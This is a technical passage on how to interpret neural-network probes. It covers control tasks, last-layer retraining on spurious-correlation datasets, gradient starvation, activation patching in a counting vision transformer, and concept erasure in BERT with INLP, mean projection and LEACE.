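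Hewitt and Liang introduced the fourth comparison in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). As a control task for a part-of-speech probe, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Unlike shuffled labels, the memorised tags remain correct when the same words appear in new sentences. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

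On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model built from BiLSTMs, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on parts of speech, but it could have memorised far more of the answers.

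Selectivity can differ between trained and untrained networks even when probe accuracy is nearly the same. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained BiLSTM, but its selectivity was 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Word identity was harder to extract from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied more on something else to reach similar accuracy. Similar accuracy on an untrained network therefore removes the evidence for a learned feature but doesn't prove that there is none.

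*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were substantially less accurate on a control task when applied to a random network instead of a trained one. Selectivity therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the network's activations, as well as on how much the probe can memorise.

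Researchers can adapt the idea to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from a model's internal states. A probe could have done this by recognising a state's position and learning how often that position led to success, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 main probes still did better with the real labels.

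### Present before training, used afterwards

Comparison with an untrained network can help show whether training formed a feature, but not whether the trained network uses it. Reservoir computing, which Zhang and Bowman describe as a forerunner of their own method, is a clear example. Engineers leave a recurrent network at its random starting weights and train only a readout on top, and such systems have handled tasks like speech recognition. Because the recurrent weights never change, a probe on that part of the network scores the same before and after training, even though the output depends entirely on the features there.

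An ordinary network's readout can also learn to use a layer that was never trained. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a toy network to compute the ANDs of its inputs. It also trained a version with the first layer frozen at random values, which learned a similar pattern of readout weights. Retraining only the last layer of a network likewise relies on the new readout being able to use whatever is already in the activations.

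Qwen3-4B could therefore use information about faults even if training never formed a feature for it. Testing whether it does would require intervening on its activations, which FactoryBench did not do.

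## Bird classifiers that rely on the background: retraining the final layer

FactoryBench trained probes on a model without changing the model. We can also replace a classifier's final layer with a new one trained on the frozen activations, and see whether the network's answers improve. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* with image classifiers that relied on the background.

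Their best-known test used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. The network has to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In 95% of the 4,795 training pictures the background matches the bird, so a network could classify most of them correctly from the background alone. The other 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Researchers call the background a spurious feature and the bird the core feature.

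Average accuracy does not reveal the problem, because a network that used only the background would be right about 95% of the time on data like this. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background and reported the lowest of the four, called worst-group accuracy.

The researchers took ResNet-50, an image network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection, and trained it further on Waterbirds. Its last layer takes a weighted sum of 2,048 activations. They then froze everything before that layer and trained a new last layer on about 500 other pictures, with equal numbers from each group, so that the background no longer predicted the answer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%,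 because the background helps on pictures like the training ones.

The new layer can only reweight what the frozen layers supply, so any information it uses about the bird must already be in their activations. It could not have learned to recognise birds from the 500 balanced pictures alone, since worst-group accuracy was only 35.6% when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on them. They conclude that the network already had the bird feature but gave it too little weight.

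### Where the bird feature came from

The new layer is a probe, so the objections to probes apply to it. Its success shows that the bird feature was present, but not that the network learned the feature from training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues investigated where the feature came from by varying how the network was trained.

| How the frozen layers were trained | Worst-group accuracy, original last layer | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer |
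|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds without mismatched pictures | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| Waterbirds only, from random weights | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% |

A network that had never trained on Waterbirds did almost as well as one that had, so most of the bird feature came from ImageNet. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that training on Waterbirds contributed even less in ConvNeXt, a larger network pretrained on a version of ImageNet whose categories include many of the same birds. The network's score after last-layer retraining was 94% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it.

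Of the networks in the table, the one trained from random weights comes closest to lacking the feature. Even with a retrained last layer, it did little better than chance on its worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small training set.

CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, gives better evidence that ordinary training can form a feature and then underweight it. The task is to tell whether a person is blond, and only 1% of the training pictures show blond men. Replacing the last layer of a network trained on CelebA from random weights raised its score from 39.8% to 85.0%. ImageNet features alone reached 73.1%.

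### Underweighted does not mean unused

The network uses the bird feature with a new last layer, and its earlier scores suggest that it also did with the original one. The original network got at least 74.9% of every group right, whereas a classifier that used only the background would get nearly all mismatched pictures wrong.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that networks with their original last layers could classify the birds once a plain grey background replaced the misleading one. A network trained on the usual mixture scored 73.8% on its worst group with ordinary backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. For a network trained without any mismatched pictures, the score rose from 38.4% to 94%.

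The reason is that the two features' contributions roughly add up:

score for the whole picture ≈ score for the bird alone + score for the background alone

Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", and in one image the duck contributes +2 and the forest behind it −3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as "landbird". The bird feature still moved the score by 2, so by this report's definition it was used, even though the classification was wrong.

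The same distinction helps explain what other remedies do. Group DRO is a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, it reached 90.6% on Waterbirds, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After both networks received new last layers, the scores were 90.0% and 91.1%. Group DRO had mostly improved how the last layer weighted the features, which were about equally good in both networks.

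### How an easy feature can starve a harder one

These networks began with most of the features they needed. When a network has to learn a feature itself, though, an easier feature can remove the training signal for learning it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for one case of this effect, in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones.

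It follows from the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy. Let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let s be the network's score, and let m = y·s, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. The loss on one picture is

L = log(1 + e^(−m))

and its gradient for any weight θ in the network is

∂L/∂θ = −[1 / (1 + e^m)] · ∂m/∂θ

Training changes each weight in proportion to this gradient. The factor in square brackets is 0.5 when m = 0, 0.12 when m = 2 and 0.007 when m = 5. It scales the gradient for every weight, including those in early layers that might have learned to detect a beak. Once a picture's background makes the network confident, that picture has almost no further effect on any weight.

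Suppose a classifier has two inputs that each predict the label y = ±1 perfectly, a strong background signal x₁ = y and a weak bird signal x₂ = 0.1y. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and multiplying the score by y gives the margin m = w₁ + 0.1w₂. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes w₂ by a tenth as much as w₁. When m reaches 5, w₁ is 4.95 and w₂ is 0.495, so the bird signal contributes only 0.05 to m. On a picture whose background doesn't match the bird, the background's contribution changes sign, m is −4.9, and the classifier predicts the wrong label with high confidence. Without the background signal, the gradient would have stayed large until w₂ grew enough to produce a large margin alone, reaching m = 5 at w₂ = 50.

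Mismatched pictures counteract starvation. One with m = −4.9 has a factor of 0.993, which gives it about 150 times the pull of a matched picture with m = 5. But a network can also fit a few exceptions by memorising them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give this as a reason why rare counterexamples may not stop a classifier from relying on a spurious feature.

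*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated the effect on points in a plane, using a network with 500 hidden units. When a straight line could not quite separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard remedies did not change this. A penalty on large scores did, by keeping m from growing so far that the gradient disappears.

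The paper also defines starvation formally. Let z₂ be the trained network's response to feature 2 and s₁ the strength of feature 1 in the data. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

so that strengthening the first feature weakens the response to the second. *Gradient Starvation* proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in very wide networks. But its proof uses an approximation in which the features stay fixed from the start of training and only the response to them changes. The theorem therefore explains underweighting better than it explains a feature that never forms.

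Starvation also requires the network to learn the spurious feature first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that the network does this when the spurious feature is common and stronger than the core one.

### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examined which features count as easy, measuring a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, each of 50 coordinates predicted the label perfectly. A single cut separated the classes along one coordinate. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, which required four cuts.

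Several kinds of network learned to use only the simplest coordinate. When Shah and colleagues shuffled its values between examples, the networks ranked the two classes no better than chance. Shuffling all the other coordinates at once had no effect. Yet the same kinds of network, when trained on data without the simple coordinate, learned the banded coordinates and classified every example correctly.

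The networks relied on the simple coordinate even when this lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, the simple coordinate could predict only 95% of the labels while the complex ones could predict all of them, and the networks still scored about 95%.

Shuffling inputs shows that a network ignores a feature, but not whether the network formed it. Shah and colleagues also proved a result about the weights of a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple coordinate, one slightly more complex coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. With high probability, the hidden units' weights on the complex coordinate hardly change from their small random starting values. Training in this case forms no feature for the complex coordinate, although the random weights still pass on a little information about it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined simplicity bias more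 generally for networks of this kind in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

For deeper networks, we need to look at the activations. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with Dominoes, a family of datasets based on one of Shah and colleagues' designs. The top half of each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. Depending on the dataset, it shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on their worst group in all three datasets.

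They then trained a new last layer on balanced pictures, both for the original network and for a comparison network that had trained only on the top halves and so had no reason to learn anything about the bottom ones. On 7s and 9s, the new layer scored 99% with the original network and about 92% with the comparison network, which suggests that the original had learned something about the bottom digit. On clothes, the two networks did about equally well, and the comparison network scored 92.1%. On cars and trucks, they were again about equal, but the comparison network scored only 61.4%.

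So the same 0% had different causes. The high score on clothes isn't evidence that the network learned a feature for them, because features for recognising a 0 or a 1 work nearly as well. There is also little sign that the network learned to tell cars from trucks. But the harder feature did form when 1% or 5% of the training pictures were mismatched. In all three versions, a new last layer then did better on the original network than on the comparison network.

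### When a new last layer fails

If retraining the last layer does not repair a network, the core feature may be missing, but there are other possible explanations, including the choice of retraining data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the proportion of mismatched examples in both the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining brought significant gains only when the new data were better balanced than the old. A failure on unbalanced data is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing, because the background still predicts the label in those data and the new layer can learn to rely on it as the old one did. Balanced data can be hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender found that with very few mismatched examples, researchers could not reliably choose between models or tune the correction methods.

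The feature may also be easier to read at an earlier point in the network. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every location in a picture. Each filter produces a map of activations, which the network averages into one number before the last layer. In a Dominoes picture, one filter may respond to both the digit at the top and the truck at the bottom. These responses are at separate locations in the map, but averaging merges them, and no reweighting afterwards can separate them.

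To measure the damage, Chew and Wang replaced either the core half or the spurious half of a picture with one from another picture and recorded how much the output changed. The core share is

core share = E_core / (E_core + E_spurious)

where each E is the size of the change. They averaged this over many pictures.

| Network | Core share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% |
| New last layer | 81.6% |
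| New last layer and last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| New last layer, with learned attention instead of averaging | 95.2% |
| Trained on data without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |

The attention module sets the weight given to each location. With it, the network depended on the core half almost as much as a network trained without the correlation. A researcher who had retrained only the last layer might have concluded that the network represented the core feature poorly. But a trained attention module is a more flexible probe than a single layer, so some of the improvement may come from what the module itself learned.

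*ShadowTransfer* (2026) applied a similar test to three networks that find shadows in overhead images and do poorly on a city absent from their training. Each network has an encoder, which computes features, and a decoder, which turns them into a map of the shadows. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new decoder on about 110 images of the new city. This restored performance for DINOv3 and MAMNet but not for OGLANet, and *ShadowTransfer* attributes that failure to the encoder.

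They also tried the reverse, resetting the encoder to its pretrained weights and retraining it with the decoder frozen. DINOv3 performed worse than before because its decoder was fitted to the old encoder's activations. Retraining the early part of a network can therefore fail because it no longer matches the later part.

### Forgetting and unlearning

A mismatch of this kind can also arise when a network learns one task after another and gets worse at the earlier ones. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish two causes of such forgetting. The network may lose its encoding of a feature, or it may keep the encoding while the readout no longer lines up with it. They treat each feature i as a vector φᵢ in the space of activations and define its capacity as

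Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 when a feature is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as they overlap. Take two vectors of length 1. At right angles, each has capacity 1. At 60 degrees, each has 0.8. If one of these overlapping vectors then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. Later layers cannot restore lost capacity.

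Suppose the network has only one feature, which points along the first axis, and the readout measures that axis. Further training turns the feature to the second axis. Its capacity is still 1, but the old readout gives zero. A new readout along the second axis recovers the feature completely. In a simplified model, Masip and colleagues show that features inactive during the new task do not change unless the training method includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights and can make such features fade.

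Machine unlearning aims to make a network forget certain data, so that it resembles a network retrained from scratch without that data, while using less computation. Researchers usually compare the two networks' outputs, but Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that networks with identical outputs can diverge after one more training step on the last layer. Training on one input in that step changes the output for any other input in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs' activations.

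The traffic-light networks A and B show why. Both output the colour, but A stores (colour, 0) and B stores (colour, position). Suppose we train each network's last layer for one step on a normal red light, which A stores as (1, 0) and B as (1, 1). A green light mounted upside down is (0, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. The dot product of the two lights' stored features is 0 in A and 1 in B, so the step can change the output for the upside-down light in B but not in A. Further training can therefore reveal a difference in features that no comparison of the original outputs could reveal.

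Dolgova and colleagues also prove that unlearning can require a feature the original network never formed. In their example, a shortcut always predicts the label. A more complex feature, the product of two signs, predicts the label in the data to be kept and the opposite label in the data to be deleted. The two groups cancel out, so a network trained on all the data never learns the product. A network retrained without the deleted data learns it and relies far less on the shortcut. This can happen even when the deleted share is tiny, because the deleted examples have larger values.

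One study tested eight unlearning methods on a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images, after removing 20% of the data. The researchers froze each network and trained a new last layer to classify flowers. The network retrained from scratch reached 90.3% accuracy, and the unlearned ones ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. Accuracy was generally lower for networks that were missing more of the retrained network's features.

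But a high score on flowers does not mean that unlearning worked. The best method, IU, scored 89.7%, the same as the original network before any unlearning, and lacked almost exactly as much of the retrained network's features as the original did, so it may have changed very little. Dolgova and colleagues therefore also intervened on the features directly. Restoring the missing features and removing those without a counterpart in the retrained network generally brought the unlearned networks' later behaviour closer to the retrained network's.

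## Vision transformers that count: influence where a probe finds little

In most of the experiments so far, probes found more than the network needed, but they can also find less. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, probed and patched the same kinds of activations in an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, patching some activations could change the model's answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them.

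A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and uses one token for each patch. It also has an extra token, CLS, which gathers information from the others. The classifier computes its answer from CLS alone after the last layer. Huang and Chang took a 12-layer vision transformer already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on pictures of 1 to 10 black shapes, each either a square filling one patch or a rectangle filling three. The model learned to count the shapes perfectly, including in pictures it had not seen in training.

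### Patching and probing the same tokens

Huang and Chang used pairs of pictures for patching. In their main example, one picture contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square. The model answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. They copied the activations of chosen tokens from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed.

In the early layers, copying the rectangle's tokens into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying empty patches over the rectangle changed it from 2 to 1. We would expect this if each token still mainly described its own patch.

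More surprisingly, in the middle layers, copying the square's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. The square appears in both pictures, so copying its token would change nothing if the token described only the square. By the middle layers, the token must therefore carry some information about the rest of the picture.

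Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token, either CLS or a randomly chosen object token.

| Layers | Count readable from an object token? | Does patching an object token change the answer? | Count readable from CLS? | Does patching CLS change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poorly | Yes, if it adds or removes an object | Poorly | No |
| Middle | Weakly | Yes, even for an object in both pictures | Yes, over 90% | No |
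| Final | Yes, over 90% | No | Yes | Yes |

In the final layers, the object tokens track the count, but changing them does not affect the answer. After the last layer, changing them cannot affect it, because the classifier reads only the CLS token. In one example, though, patching the object tokens had already stopped affecting the answer three layers before the end.

The CLS result in the middle layers is harder to interpret. Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation is that later layers are still adding information from the object tokens to CLS, which would reduce the effect of a copied count. The model may therefore use the count in CLS even though replacing it once has no effect.

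They also tested how much of the count a middle-layer object token carries by copying the rectangle's activations from a picture of four objects into a picture of the rectangle alone. The answer rose from 1 to 2 in some middle layers, but never to 4. Copying one of the squares as well raised it to 3 at most, and copying two squares still did not produce 4. Huang and Chang conclude that these tokens hold an inaccurate count. But CLS may already have gathered part of the old count before the copy, so even an accurate token could produce too low an answer.

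The probing task was also harder, because the probe had to pick the exact count out of ten possibilities, whereas the main patching test only compared 1 with 2. A token that tracked the count only roughly would give a poor probe score but could still change a 1 to a 2.

### The premise that unreadable means unusable

*Amnesic Probing* starts with a probe, then removes a property from BERT's activations and checks how the output changes. According to the paper, if the probe does no better than chance, "the information cannot be used by the model".

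Concluding that a model cannot use information because a probe fails to find it requires two assumptions. The first is that if a probe fails, the activation does not contain the information. The second is that if one activation does not contain the information, the model cannot use it. The first can fail because the probe is weak or the sample is small, the reasons Su and Zhang gave. The second fails if the information is spread over several tokens, or if the network computes the property later from other signals.

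The counting study casts doubt on the premise but does not refute it, because the probes on middle-layer object tokens recovered a little information about the count. A much smaller network provides a clearer counterexample.

### Nonlinear encoding

BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, set *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* about a network that predicts eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food. At one layer, seven of the features each have their own direction, and the sign of the activations' projection onto that direction gives the answer. Entrants had to find the eighth feature and explain how the network represents it.

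The eighth feature is whether the text mentions a country. It shares an axis with food. The sign of the position on that axis shows whether the text mentions a food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country. Some made-up positions illustrate the pattern:

| Text | Position *u* | Food? | Country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We ate pizza" | +3 | Yes | No |
| "We ate pizza in Italy" | +1 | Yes | Yes |
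| "She lives in Italy" | −1 | No | Yes |
| "She lives alone" | −3 | No | No |

A linear probe finds food easily, since *u* is positive exactly when the text mentions a food. For country, the probe computes *wu* + *b* and answers "yes" when the result is positive. But *u* averages 0 both for texts that mention a country and for texts that don't. Trained by logistic regression, the usual method, the probe ends up with *w* = 0 and *b* = 0 and can only guess.

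The network's next layer can recover the feature with two units, because

|u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u)

and 2 − |u| is positive only for the two texts that mention Italy. A nonlinear probe can do the same.

In the real network, a linear probe for country did no better than chance, but a small nonlinear probe was about 97% accurate. The network also uses the feature. When one entrant pushed the activations of texts that mention a country away from the centre, the network changed its answer about country on 99% of them, while its other seven answers barely changed. The premise is false if "probe" means a linear probe, as in *Amnesic Probing*.

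A feature can also look nonlinear because the researcher has labelled it differently from how the network stores it. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) labelled each square black, white or empty, and reported that linear probes were poor at reading the board from the network's activations while nonlinear probes did well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then succeeded. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the comparison and measured 74.5% accuracy for a linear probe with the old labels and 98.6% with the new ones.

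Let m be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, which is +1 for black. A linear probe can add m and t but cannot multiply them, so it cannot compute the colour from them. A researcher who tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model did not keep track of the board.

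In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered language models toward a task, such as naming a country's capital, by adding a direction to their activations. Nadaf also applied each model's output layer to earlier activations to see whether the right answer was already readable there. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the answer was not readable at any layer. A nonlinear probe then found the answer in five of those ten.

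The other five are weaker evidence than they appear. The added direction seems to specify which task to perform, whereas the probes tested for the answer in runs without that direction, when the model may not have been computing the answer. Steering can also work through a dormant direction.

### Too little data for the probe

Huang and Chang's dataset had 1,000 pictures, with a quarter held out for testing, which left 750 examples to train a probe on 768 activations. With fewer examples than activations, a linear probe can usually fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are random, so it can easily learn chance patterns in the sample instead of the signal. By comparison, the accuracy of the linear probes in the 2023 Othello study levelled off only at about 100,000 examples.

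Lack of data cannot fully explain the weak result, because the same number of pictures was enough for over 90% accuracy on CLS in the middle layers and on object tokens in the final layers. It may still contribute, since a fainter signal needs more examples. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, note that a linear probe can miss even a linearly represented feature under superposition, where a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

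### Information spread over tokens, or computed later

Suppose each object token records only that its patch contains an object. It records the same thing whether the picture has one object or ten, so no probe can read the total from a single object token. But erasing one of these tokens lowers the model's count by one, because a later layer adds them up.

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a small model trained to count black stones on a Go board. They trained a probe to detect whether a single token contained a black stone. Adding up its predictions over all 361 tokens gave the exact count. When they masked one to five of the stone tokens, the model's count fell by exactly the number masked.

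The masking is better evidence than the probe. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counting Circuits* that a linear probe can count objects in such simple pictures with over 99% accuracy before the model has processed the input at all. They patched a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using pairs of pictures with different numbers of dots. Before layer 15, copying all the image tokens together from one picture to the other usually changed the answer to the copied picture's count. After that, the influence moved to the last token of the prompt, much as it moves from the object tokens to CLS in Huang and Chang's model.

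In these cases, the model still computes the total from other information, such as the presence of an object, rather than taking it from any one token. Huang and Chang's middle-layer tokens may hold an intermediate signal of this kind, perhaps a partial count.

An intervention on a single token can also miss a feature that is spread across tokens. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked six language models to count identical items in a text. A linear readout could recover the count from the last token of the prompt, but changing the count there along the readout's direction almost never changed the answer. Shifting it at all the item positions in the middle layers did change the answer in three of the models.

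### What a failed probe supports

A failed probe is evidence that a property is absent in the form and place tested. In the BlueDot network, for example, the failed linear probe shows that country has no direction of its own at that layer. The network must still have some feature for country, because it identifies texts that mention a country about 96% of the time. If a network's answers reliably follow a property that other cues cannot predict, the network must carry information about that property somewhere.

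When the output gives no such clue, a researcher can strengthen a claim of absence by checking that the probe could have found the feature. One way is to train the same kind of probe, on the same number of examples, for a property known to be present in those activations. Another is to add examples until accuracy stops rising. It also helps to try other ways of labelling the property, and to give the probe several tokens at once, at every layer.

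Nonlinear probes can detect more forms of encoding than linear ones, but they need a control. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a powerful probe may compute a feature itself instead of reading it from the network. When Nadaf's nonlinear probe predicted an object's typical colour, the right colour was among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. An identical probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, because there were only a few colours to choose from.

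The strongest evidence that a layer doesn't represent a property comes from comparing all its activations on pairs of inputs that differ only in that property. If the activations are identical for every token, no probe could find the property there, and no later layer can recover it. Network A in the traffic-light example meets this condition for the position of the lamp. Real networks seldom erase a difference completely, so a researcher would also need to check whether the remaining difference is larger than in an untrained network, and whether changing it affects the output.

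## BERT and grammatical categories: removing a property and watching the output

*Amnesic Probing* deleted grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how well the model could still predict words. A probe could easily read where phrases begin and end, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Deleting other properties lowered BERT's accuracy, in two cases almost to zero. Later work found that much of this loss came from the method of deletion.

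### How amnesic probing works

The study covered six properties of a word. Two were parts of speech, in a coarse set of 12 (noun, verb, determiner and so on) and a fine set of 45. The others were the word's dependency label, which gives its grammatical role, such as subject; the type of named entity it belongs to, if any; whether a phrase starts at the word; and whether one ends there. For each property, the researchers did the following:

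1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's last-layer activations.
2. Erase the property from those activations, so that a new linear probe does no better than guessing the commonest value.
3. Pass the edited activations to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.
4. Repeat the measurement after removing equally many random directions. Almost any edit does some damage, so only damage beyond this random control is evidence of use.
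5. Attach the true value of the property to the edited activations, retrain the output layer and see whether accuracy recovers. If it does not, the erasure removed something else as well.

The restoration test in step 5 is lenient, because some of the recovery may come from the retraining instead of the labels.

For the erasure, the researchers used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Null It Out*. A linear classifier multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W to get a score for each value of the property. The nullspace of W contains the directions along which h can move without changing any score. INLP keeps only the part of h that lies in the nullspace:

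h′ = (I − W⁺W) h

Here I is the identity matrix and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix may not have one. Since WW⁺W = W, every score in Wh′ is zero, so the classifier can no longer distinguish the values. If W has a single row, this is the formula for removing one direction.

One round is rarely enough, because a new classifier trained on h′ can usually still predict the property from other directions. INLP therefore keeps training classifiers and removing the directions they use until a new classifier scores within one percentage point of guessing.

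### What BERT lost

In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94% of the time before any edit.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest value) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal | With true labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
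| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase start | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that can be read from BERT's representations but is not used. Accidentally removing other information along with the property is unlikely to explain this result, because doing so can make an unused property look used but will seldom hide a real effect.

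The result depends on the layer and the inputs. When BERT had to predict hidden words from context, its accuracy was 57.7%. Erasing phrase ends lowered that by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. Erasing phrase boundaries did more harm in the middle layers, around layers 5 to 7, than elsewhere, although the loss for phrase starts was still small. BERT may use phrase boundaries in its middle layers and no longer use them at the end.

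Removing dependency labels caused the largest drop in accuracy, but this is weak evidence that BERT uses them. To remove the labels, INLP took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much, and restoring the labels did not bring it back to its original level.

BERT's errors after coarse part of speech was erased suggest that the erasure removed the intended information. When BERT had to predict hidden words, its accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. It began to put nouns, verbs and adjectives where function words belonged, replacing "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final" in some sentences.

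### Mean projection and LEACE

INLP removes so many directions because each round removes the direction that best separates two groups of activations, which is often not the one along which their averages differ. The averages can therefore still differ after a round, and the next classifier will detect that difference.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed removing the difference between the averages directly. Their method is called mean projection. For a property with two values, let δ be the average activation for one value minus the average for the other. Mean projection removes that direction:

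h′ = h − (δ·h / δ·δ) δ

The two averages are now equal. Removing gender from a set of word vectors this way took one projection, compared with 10 to 15 for INLP.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant answer, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if every value of the property has the same average activation. To see why equal averages are enough, imagine replacing each activation with the average for its value of the property. Because the probe is linear and the loss is convex, this cannot increase the average loss. If the averages are equal, the probe now receives the same input every time and gives a constant answer. Its loss on the original activations was therefore no lower than the loss of that constant answer.

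The guarantee covers the probe's loss but not its accuracy. Suppose four fifths of one class lie at +1 and the rest at −4, while the other class is the mirror image. Both classes average 0, so an ordinary probe learns nothing, but a threshold at 0 would classify 80% of the examples correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to outliers. They also offer a version that uses a kind of median, but it takes a lot of computation in hundreds of dimensions.

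Many linear edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. With two values it works out to

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Like mean projection, LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ. But mean projection removes everything that lies along δ, whereas LEACE uses the correlations in Σ to estimate how much of it is due to the property and removes only that.

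An example from Belrose and colleagues shows the difference. Let x₁ and z each be +1 or −1, chosen independently and at random. Suppose a network stores x₁ and x₂ = x₁ + z, and we want to erase z. The INLP columns show the results of applying its procedure to the same four points.

| Stored (x₁, x₂) | z | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
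| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
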